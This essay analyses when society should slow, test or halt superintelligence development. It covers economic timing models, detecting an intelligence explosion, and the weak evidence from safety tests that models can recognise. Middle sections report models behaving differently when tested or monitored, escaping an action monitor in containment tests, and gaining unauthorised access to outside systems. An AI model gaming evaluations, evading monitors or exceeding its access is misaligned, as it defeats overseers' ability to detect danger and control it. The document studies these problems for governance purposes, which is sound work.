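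The newest version of the paper concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner). This is an argument against stopping forever, but the safest speed could still be slower than today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business leaders, quotes the paper's finding that faster growth can increase step risk, yet concludes that caution should guide the direction of development rather than slow it. The paper does not establish this conclusion for superintelligence, where most of the danger may come with one advance. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with Trammell's input, advised readers not to change their views much because of an earlier version of the paper.

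Speeding up AI alone is also different from speeding up all technology. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, a reader raised an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, more money and chips would speed up the development of dangerous AI more than the development of ways to control it.

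How long to wait depends largely on whether safety progress comes from time or from more capable AI. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If safety research simply needs time, launching a year earlier adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If it depends entirely on having better systems to study, developers could build those systems a year sooner, learn the same lessons and launch at the same risk. Safety progress probably depends on both. If other dangers to humanity's survival carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, launching a year earlier would make humanity less likely to survive if even one-twentieth of safety progress depended on time. It would still raise the life expectancy of people alive today unless more than about nine-tenths of that progress depended on time.

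## How much can monitoring reveal about how close and how dangerous superintelligence is?

The models of when to launch assume that people know how dangerous superintelligence would be and how fast research is making it safer. In practice, people have to estimate both the danger and how soon superintelligence could arrive. A society might put the chance of superintelligence within three years at 40 percent and the chance that it would be dangerous at 30 percent. Together these give a 12 percent chance of a dangerous system within three years. A 15 percent chance of arrival and an 80 percent chance of danger give the same 12 percent, but a society with those estimates probably has more time and much more safety work to do.

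Evidence about how close superintelligence is may reveal little about how dangerous it would be, and vice versa. For instance, if a model fails at ordinary office work, superintelligence seems further away, but the failure doesn't show whether a more capable model would be safe.

### Detecting a change of pace

If AI starts to automate AI research, progress should speed up, so monitoring how close superintelligence is means, in large part, looking for acceleration. One way to do this is a sequential test, which compares two fixed hypotheses, such as steady growth and accelerating growth. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios as each new piece of evidence arrives, and stops when the evidence so far is 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. This threshold keeps both kinds of error at about 5 percent.

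Quickest change detection fits AI better because it allows steady growth to speed up at an unknown date. In a simple example, steady growth has a 2 percent chance each month of giving way to acceleration. Once a month, an observer reads an index of progress, which is high 30 percent of the time under steady growth and 60 percent of the time under acceleration. Each high reading therefore doubles the odds that growth has accelerated. The probability of acceleration is 4 percent after one high reading, 23 percent after three in a row, 57 percent after five and 92 percent after eight. If the fourth reading had been low, the probability would have fallen to 15 percent.

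The observer raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) describes the standard result that such a rule gives the best trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of 50 percent, up to half of all alarms would be false. With a threshold of 90 percent, at most one in ten would be false, but the alarm would come three months later even if every reading were high. The delay would usually be longer, since 40 percent of readings would be low even during an acceleration. The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a late one would do.

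The simple rule can fail when the observer sees only other people's conclusions. Krishnamurthy analyses a case in which each person makes a private observation, considers earlier decisions and announces only a decision. An official who watches these announcements may do best to declare a change when its probability is at one level but not when it is higher, because people have started to copy one another and their decisions carry less information. A government that receives only AI companies' verdicts on their own models could face a similar problem, so it has reason to ask for the underlying data.

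### How much warning would there be?

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon an ideal observer could tell an intelligence explosion from steady growth. In its model, AI advances through separate improvements, or "ideas", that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies capability by some factor, and more capable AI finds the next idea sooner.

Whether progress explodes depends on r, the ratio between the returns to extra research effort and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, ideas arrive so much faster over time that capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which never happens if r is 1 or less. No real system could reach infinite capability, so that date marks where the model breaks down. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimate of r, about 1.39, and start with capability doubling about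 every 4.5 months. They present the results as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts.

The observer knows how often ideas arrive at the start and how much each one would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. After a number of ideas fixed in advance, the observer makes a single decision between steady and accelerating growth. The number needed is roughly

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

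where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea, and z depends on the error the observer will accept. At an error rate of 5 percent, z is 1.645 and the first factor is about 3.2.

The power of two-thirds arises because each idea adds more evidence than the last. After k ideas, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by kℓ, and the kth idea adds evidence roughly proportional to k²ℓ². Summing this over n ideas gives a total roughly proportional to n³ℓ², so the number of ideas needed to reach a given total is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs only about four times as many ideas.

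The table gives exact results for ideas of different sizes.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | 90% range for time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10% increase | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
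| Tenfold increase | 5 | 24.9 months | 9 days | 2–19 days |

Small, frequent improvements would give the most warning. The observer could make the decision with about 60 percent of the expected time still left, after capability had risen less than fourfold. If each idea doubled capability, only 9 percent of the time would be left at the decision, and capability would already be 512 times its starting level. The observer needs to see fewer ideas when they are large, but each one takes longer to arrive and brings capability closer to superintelligence.

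On average, none of the four cases leaves enough time for a response that takes a year. Li and colleagues also calculate when such a response must begin to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. With ideas that double capability, it must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Their example starts at 4.5 months, so that deadline has passed before the observer collects any evidence.

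Even for an observer who knows every parameter, uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same as a proportion of that time, however long they watch. With doubling-sized ideas, the 90 percent range is about 10 to 32 months at the start. When the average time left falls to two months, the range is still about one month to more than three.

Real observers know less than the ideal one. Observers who do not know the starting rate might need about 1.6 times as many ideas, although Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. If they do not know how strong the acceleration would be, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a small error, because a slight acceleration looks almost the same as steady growth. The table's figures also do not apply to an alarm that observers check after every idea, or to an acceleration that begins partway through the record. An observer who is free to stop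 early might decide sooner on average, but Li and colleagues do not calculate how much sooner.

Ideas are also hard to count. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and the next day three were removed from the collection because of a sign error. Li and colleagues mention another indicator from OpenAI, that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That figure measures activity, and doubling the activity might produce far less than double the number of useful ideas.

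Some features of the real world would give people more time than the table suggests. One published estimate puts r between about 0.7 and 2.1. Li and colleagues turn that range into an illustrative probability distribution, which gives a 26 percent chance that r is too low for an explosion and, if r is high enough, a 7 percent chance that the explosion takes more than ten years. A fixed delay in putting each idea to use would also keep capability from ever becoming infinite, although with a three-month delay its logarithm would still double about every six months. Observers could also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as direct measurements of how much research AI does without human help.

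Direct measurements can also be slow and disputed. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months after that date. In two of the four cases in the table, that delay is longer than the time left after detection.

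### What is a passed test worth?

Tests for danger raise a different problem, because a system may behave differently when it recognises them. Consider a system with a 30 percent prior probability of being dangerous, meaning here that it has harmful goals of its own. (A test of the system's goals could not reveal whether the people who control it would use it to seize power.) Safe systems pass a certain test 90 percent of the time. If dangerous systems pass it 20 percent of the time, the probability of danger after a pass is

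(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

If dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, they might pass 80 percent of the time. The same result would then reduce the probability only from 30 to about 28 percent. Someone who thought each of the two pass rates equally likely to be correct would end up at 19 percent.

The two tests differ so much because a safe system is 4.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass the good test, but only 1.125 times as likely to pass the recognised test. It would take about 13 independent passes on the recognised test to provide as much evidence as one pass on the good test, because 1.125 must be raised to the 13th power to exceed 4.5. Even a safe system would pass all 13 only about 25 percent of the time.

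Failures on the recognised test are still useful evidence. Dangerous systems fail it 20 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent, so a failure raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 30 to 46 percent. A developer who is reassured by passes but explains failures away would therefore be discarding the stronger evidence.

The 13 passes also have to be independent, and they probably would not be, because a system that recognises one test may well recognise the next. Suppose six out of seven dangerous systems recognise every test and pass as often as safe systems do, while the seventh never recognises any and passes 20 percent of the time. Dangerous systems still pass 80 percent of the time on average. But repeated testing can only rule out the kind that never recognises tests, so the probability of danger never drops below 27 percent, however many tests a system passes.

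A different kind of check can therefore reveal more than repeating the same test. Suppose 95 percent of safe systems and 50 percent of dangerous ones would get through a period of monitored work without an alarm. For a system that had passed the recognised test once, getting through that period without an alarm would reduce the probability of danger from 28 to 17 percent, while passing the test again would reduce it only to 25 percent.

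### Models that suspect a test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found strong signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

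The 96 percent figure cannot simply replace the 80 percent in the worked example, because a safe model may also notice a test and would then behave as it always does. A pass is weaker evidence of safety when a dangerous model can notice the test and behave better as a result. AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Nobody has a collection of seriously dangerous models in which to measure how often this happens, so the likelihood ratio of the best-known safety tests is largely a guess.

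Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. Developers can also make tests more realistic. Watching a model do real work largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, but people may discover a danger only after it has caused harm.

Developers often use one AI system to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while working, but this kind of monitoring is also getting harder. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong mathematics student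 about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

AISI also ran simulated containment tests with a monitor that could check actions but not written reasoning. In the least protected setting, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

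People may miss clear evidence in the records because they look in the wrong place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider search is much better evidence that there were no more such cases, but it came at least seven months after the January case.

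These cases also suggest that a model does not always behave well when it suspects a test. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that mistakes the real world for a test might do things that it would otherwise avoid.

### An outside check on Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low, because they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. The weak points it lists in this argument include evaluation awareness and the possibility of sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as models grow.

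Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of the models' training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

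If the methods behind a report of low risk would have produced much the same report had the risk been higher, the report should hardly change a reader's estimate of the risk. The models' limited abilities are stronger evidence of low risk, but only for those models. That evidence will no longer apply as AI becomes more capable, and a society that had relied on it would be back near its original estimate of the danger.

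The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version was still useful because it included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

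### Could the answers come too late?

In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving argues that people should pause now rather than wait for monitoring to settle the matter. Irving was AISI's chief scientist and now has the same role at Resolution, a new research organisation. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AI smarter than people will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He does not claim that the figure is precise, since it reflects basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

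Irving's argument depends on a difference between the systems people can study and the ones they worry about. According to Reed's summary of an interview with him, all the evidence that companies' alignment plans might work comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Irving expects a significant change when AI passes that level, so experiments on today's models might give the same results whether or not superintelligence would be safe. He also thinks the dangerous abilities are close to ones companies already train for. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he lists hacking, persuasion, hiding thoughts from people, and planning and coordination among AI agents.

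Irving is less certain about timing. He thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years but could also take 10 to 20. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now" and dismissed attempts to pick the exact moment. Li and colleagues' results give him some support, since a warning based only on the pace of progress could leave very little time to respond. Irving also writes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

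Monitoring can still be useful even if it doesn't settle the disagreements. If we start from Irving's 50 percent, passing the good test in the worked example would lower the probability of danger to 18 percent, and failing it would raise it to 89 percent. Either result could change a decision. Researchers can also study systems that surpass people without waiting for superintelligence. AI already surpasses people in parts of mathematics, where researchers can check whether people can supervise work they couldn't have done themselves. Amodei similarly argues that current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

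Companies may also be able to provide better evidence than they do now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) agrees with much of Irving's diagnosis. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the benchmarks. She proposes that companies publish their evidence about risk so that outsiders can examine it and develop common standards instead of relying on private judgements. This would make weak tests easier to recognise, although it would not make them stronger.

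The strength of this reply depends on whether results from current models carry over to more capable ones. If the good test has only a 50 percent chance of still working on those models, and dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones when it doesn't work, a pass lowers Irving's 50 percent to 38 percent instead of 18 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, a pass lowers it only to 48 percent, and Irving is close to right that the evidence will not arrive in time.

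Without such evidence, the argument for a pause would rest on making superintelligence safer, and Irving wants to use the time for a much wider range of alignment research. People would then also need evidence to judge whether that research had succeeded.

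## When should a society that is still learning accelerate, slow down or stop?

The models of waiting produce dates, such as a launch after 9.4 years or a pause of 1.3 years. A society that expects to learn more can do better with a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible finding. Anyone who commits to a date may have to launch a system that has just failed its tests. A policy lets people launch sooner if the findings are good, and later or never if they are bad.

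### Build now or test first?

Suppose that a successful superintelligence is worth +1, a catastrophe is worth −4, and building nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, building it has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

Building is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 20 percent. At a prior of 30 percent, building now is worth −0.5.

Now suppose society can first run the good test from the worked example on monitoring, which safe systems pass 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 20 percent. If it builds only after a pass, it has a 63 percent chance of building a safe system (0.7 × 0.9) and a 6 percent chance of building a dangerous one (0.3 × 0.2). The plan is worth 0.63 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.39, so the test makes it worth pursuing a project that society should otherwise reject.

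If dangerous systems recognise the test and pass it 80 percent of the time, a pass leaves the probability of danger at 28 percent, which is still too high to justify building. A failure would raise the probability, so society would refuse to build either way and the test has no value.

At a prior of 10 percent, building now is worth 0.5, but running the good test first raises the value to 0.73. Society should skip the test only if the delay would destroy more than about 31 percent of the value (1 − 0.5/0.73). If 2.5 percent of people die each year and miss the benefits, the delay would have to last about 15 years to destroy that much.

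| Prior probability of danger | Build now | Best plan with the good test | Best plan with the recognised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 30% | −0.50 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 60% | −2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The good test can change the decision when the prior is between about 3 and 53 percent. The recognised test can do so only between about 11 and 22 percent, and it never adds more than 0.08.

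If running the good test destroys 10 percent of the value, society should go ahead without it when the prior is below about 5.5 percent, and faster is better. Between 5.5 and 53 percent, society should slow down and test. Above 53 percent, it should stop, because the danger would be too high even after a pass. It could start again if safety research lowered the danger or if somebody invented a better test.

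Tests after the first add less value. At a prior of 30 percent, requiring two independent passes instead of one raises the value from 0.39 to 0.52. A society that has seen one pass should therefore wait for a second unless the extra delay would destroy more than about 25 percent of the value.

### Why irreversible steps deserve extra caution

Two 1974 economics papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, set out the general principle behind these results. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about the area's value, they should be more reluctant to develop it than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, because preserving it for now keeps both options open. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. In the example with a 10 percent prior, building now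 has a positive expected value, but testing first is worth 0.23 more.

The effect depends on how permanent a mistake would be. Suppose people could switch off a dangerous system after it had done damage of 0.5 instead of 4. With a 30 percent prior probability of danger, building now would be worth 0.55 and testing first 0.60. Building now would then be the better choice if the delay for testing destroyed more than about 8 percent of the value.

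The effect can also reverse if waiting is itself irreversible, because people die in the meantime or the chance to build disappears. At the 10 percent prior, a 32 percent chance of permanently losing the opportunity would be enough to make building now the better choice. The effect may also reverse if people can learn about a technology only by using it, and two economic models of AI differ mainly on this point.

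### Does learning favour slow adoption?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, regardless of how much it uses the technology. They find that society should adopt it gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. Firms that do not bear all the damage they cause will not choose the best path on their own.

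They also find that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it is growing faster, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. For example, suppose that using a technology this year brings a benefit of 1 but has a 30 percent chance of proving harmful. Society will find out at the end of the year but will be unable to withdraw it, and the harm next year would be twice the technology's productivity. If productivity grows from 1 to 1.1, the expected harm is 0.66 and adopting now is worthwhile. If productivity doubles, the expected harm is 1.2 and society should wait to find out whether the technology is harmful. Rapid progress in AI may therefore be a reason for caution as well as excitement.

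*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that society learns about AI's harms by adopting it. In the model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so society learns nothing about the harm if it adopts no AI in that period.

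Let b be the benefit of full adoption for one period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the prior probability of harm, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can withdraw the technology, it should adopt AI fully at once when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus. With b = 1 and d = 5, harmful AI causes a net loss of 4 per period, as in the build-or-test example. Without learning, the threshold would again be 20 percent. With δ = 0.9, learning by using AI raises it to 32 percent. At a prior of 30 percent, society expects to lose 0.5 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, because it will keep AI only if no harm appears.

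The table compares this with what Gans calls "lab learning", in which researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting the technology. The comparison assumes that they would detect 80 percent of harmful technologies.

| How society learns, at a 30% prior | If it can withdraw AI | If it cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt fully now (worth 0.13) | Never adopt (worth 0) |
| In the laboratory | Wait, then adopt if researchers find no harm (worth 0.41) | Wait, then adopt if researchers find no harm (worth 0.41) |

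Lab learning is better even for reversible technology if it catches more than about 54 percent of harmful cases. Gans doubts that laboratories can always catch that many, because some harms depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions use it.

When society can't withdraw the technology, the chance to learn by using it makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to try it. With the same numbers, society should adopt AI fully if the prior is below about 12 percent, partly if it is between 12 and 23 percent, and not at all above that. If there were nothing to learn, someone at 15 percent would adopt AI fully and someone at 22 percent would refuse it, but the chance to learn leads both to adopt it partly. Gans's own formula sets the limit for a trial at about 27 percent, but trials above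 23 percent have a negative expected value.

Gans focuses mainly on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can observe those harms, respond to them and try again, so his argument is a good case for releasing today's AI widely and watching what happens. It doesn't apply to a launch that could kill everyone or put permanent rulers in power, because there would be no later chance to apply what people learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit that launch better, provided researchers can learn about the danger beforehand.

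Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the reason for society to pause is to learn during the pause, and that if it can't learn, it should push forward unless it is very worried. This overlooks that a pause can also be used to make the technology safer. In the build-or-test example, research that cut the danger from 30 to 15 percent would raise the value of building from −0.5 to 0.25, even if nobody learned anything from a test.

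### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or dangerous. The company learns both by scaling, which it cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does.

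The regulator could tax, subsidise or restrict the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. New evidence can make the cap rise faster, more slowly or not at all, but the cap never falls because the model assumes nobody can reverse the technology.

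Their first theorem shows that no policy guarantees a better worst case than the cap when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. If the company learns nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than follow its own judgement, which the cap does. If the company chooses to go more slowly than the cap allows, society gains, because news bad enough to stop a company that accepts more risk would also stop a more cautious society.

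Suppose a company would suffer only a quarter of the harm from a catastrophe. It would then build at any probability of danger below 50 percent, while society's limit is 20 percent. If the regulator estimates the danger at 30 percent, its cap forbids building. If new evidence later lowers that estimate to 9 percent, the regulator raises the cap, but a company whose private evidence suggests a 60 percent danger will still hold back. Society loses a good opportunity when the company privately learns that the danger is only 5 percent but the cap still forbids building, because the regulator cannot safely rely on the company's claim. Companies that expect their evidence to be favorable therefore have a reason to let outsiders check it.

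The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its own policy. When technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the best worst-case guarantee and that a later regulator would never want to replace. A tax that fell as the company approached the cap, for example, would encourage the company to keep going after bad news, so a later regulator would do better to flatten it.

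A cap also protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call weak optimism, which grows while no disaster has happened. Suppose a technology has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 20 percent chance each year of causing a visible accident. After four years without an accident, the probability that it is dangerous is still 21 percent. The company in the example would have continued throughout, although society would have wanted to stop given the same information. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that losses from this kind of optimism, which a firm cap prevents, can be unlimited under many other policies, including a simple tax on research.

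The same results hold if society uses the time to make a dangerous technology safe, even if this gets harder as the technology grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not work out where the limit for AI should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. They judge in hindsight that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That judgement dates from 2 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. By the paper's logic, such an incident should lead a regulator to reconsider how fast the limit rises.

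### Testing again as safety improves

Bostrom's paper on timing includes a model in which society keeps testing a finished system while researchers make it safer. The system's true risk is unknown, but it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, so the average is 50 percent.

Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk at that moment. In the scenario where safety progress is very fast for 0.3 years and then slows in stages, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth after about six years.

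By the second test, safety work alone has reduced the average risk to 32 percent. Two passes lower it to about 13 percent, while two failures raise it to 56 percent. People who had committed to a date would launch at the same time in both cases.

Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards. At the last possible date, a computer compares launching with not launching for each possible set of beliefs about the risk. It then moves back a twentieth of a year and compares launching with waiting, taking into account what the next test might show. It repeats this step until it reaches the start. The problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, because society must act while seeing the risk only through noisy signals.

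A society that tests the system does better than one that follows the best fixed pause, sometimes because it launches sooner and sometimes because it launches at a lower risk. The best policy usually includes a short delay. If the system is not very risky initially, the launch typically comes within a year or two, or later if the system keeps failing tests. The percentage gains are small, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He also assumes that riskier systems fail more often, which would not hold if they recognised the tests.

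Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the build-or-test example with a 30 percent prior, always launching after a failed test would lower the plan's expected value by 0.89, taking into account the chance of failure. If society could stop only half of these launches, the plan would be worth −0.06, and abandoning the project at the start would be better. Testing is worthwhile only if society can stop the launch after at least 56 percent of failed tests.

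*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing through an intelligence explosion would undermine this ability. If the hardest safety problems took years or decades to solve, racing companies would find it very difficult to halt for that long. They would also have less time to notice the problems, and would probably solve only the easiest ones. On this view, developers have to slow down somewhat before the decisive test, because if they are going too fast they may be unable to act on its result.

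### Acting before anyone is sure that superintelligence is near

Each of these models leaves out part of the decision. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could detect an intelligence explosion, but not what society should do once it does. Bostrom's testing model begins when the system is ready, and *Technology Speed Limits* has no date on which superintelligence might suddenly arrive. None of the three includes a new world order as a separate danger.

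A small extension of the build-or-test example brings the parts together. Suppose another year of ordinary AI progress is worth 0.05. During that year, superintelligence arrives with probability a, and somebody launches it untested. If it does not arrive, society can still stop and test next year. Let V be the value of the best plan if society stops now, and U the value of an untested launch. Stopping now is better than stopping a year later if

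a × (V − U) > 0.05.

As long as the chance of arrival rises from year to year, society should continue until the inequality holds and then stop.

| Probability of danger | Untested launch (U) | Best plan after stopping (V) | Stop once the chance of arrival within a year exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.90, launch without a test | Never; go faster if possible |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.73, launch after a pass | 22% |
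| 30% | −0.50 | 0.39, launch after a pass | 5.6% |
| 60% | −2.00 | 0, do not launch | 2.5% |

When a society should stop therefore depends on both how close superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent can reasonably continue when superintelligence is close enough that someone who puts it at 30 percent should already have stopped.

The time to stop also comes before anyone can be confident that progress has sped up. In the example of quickest change detection, three high monthly readings in a row raised the probability of acceleration to 23 percent. If acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year half the time, and steady growth never would, the chance that it arrives within a year is about 11 percent. If the danger is 30 percent, society should already have stopped, even though steady growth is still the more likely explanation.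 If the danger is 10 percent, society should wait for five high readings.

Acting early will produce many false alarms, and estimates of nearness can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the date passed last month. A society that stops on weak evidence needs a way to start again when later readings are low.

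The test in the example checks the system's goals, so it can miss the danger that people will use an obedient system to create a new world order. Suppose the 30 percent danger consists of a 20 percent chance that the system is misaligned and a 10 percent chance that a small group would use an obedient system to take permanent power. The group's system would pass the test as often as any safe system, so the value of testing first would fall from 0.39 to 0.11. Recovering the lost value would require a different kind of evidence, such as who can give the system orders and who could overrule them.

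*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) comes closer to this danger by modeling households that might lose their place in the economy. In each period there is some chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI that makes the economy grow but may leave ordinary households with a much smaller share. Households can veto AI development, but enforcing the veto takes heavy government intervention that permanently reduces their consumption.

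For instance, suppose AI would make the economy grow tenfold, and a household would either keep its full share and become ten times richer, or keep only a twentieth of that share and see its consumption halve. Vetoing AI would cost the household 5 percent of its consumption. If the curvature of utility is 1, the household should veto AI only when the chance of its consumption halving is above 79 percent. If the curvature is 2, the threshold is about 50 percent.

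Households want the veto because they can't insure themselves by buying the assets that would gain most, such as founders' stakes and shares in private AI companies. If they could trade all of these, they could protect themselves fully against losing their place. Wider ownership might therefore provide some of the protection of a halt at a lower cost. But the model's only measure of success is consumption, so a future in which people were rich but powerless would qualify. Shares would also offer little protection against rulers who could confiscate them.

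### When people disagree about the probabilities

All these calculations need a prior, and people disagree widely about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters whose estimates of extreme risks from AI differed by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. People also disagree about the stakes. If a catastrophe counts as −99 instead of −4, building is acceptable only when the probability of danger is below 1 percent. To get below that threshold from 30 percent, a system would need three independent passes in a row on the good test, and 27 percent of safe systems would fail at least once.

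The precautionary principle is one response to such disagreement. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions where damage could be serious or irreversible. This version is compatible with everything in the build-or-test example. A stricter version forbids a technology until its makers prove it safe. It would rule out even a system that had passed the good test, because the probability of danger would still be 9 percent.

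In 1872 the English writer Samuel Butler argued for precaution with machines. He wrote that he feared the speed at which they were changing, not any existing machine, and he proposed destroying the most advanced ones. *Technology Speed Limits* quotes him but rejects his remedy, because he assumed that machines would turn out badly, and nobody knows whether they will.

MIRI's researchers argue on precautionary grounds against waiting and pausing later, so their draft treaty sets a low limit on training compute. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, so a limit set ten times below the dangerous level would lose its safety margin in about two years. A single breakthrough could remove most of that margin at once. The transformer, the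 design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

Halting superintelligence development for a long time could cause irreversible harm, just as building it could, for example if those enforcing the halt never give up their powers. A precautionary rule that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic outcome would therefore forbid both building and halting. MIRI's researchers avoid this problem by asking leaders to weigh the probability and size of the harms for pauses of different lengths, so leaders still need rough probabilities.

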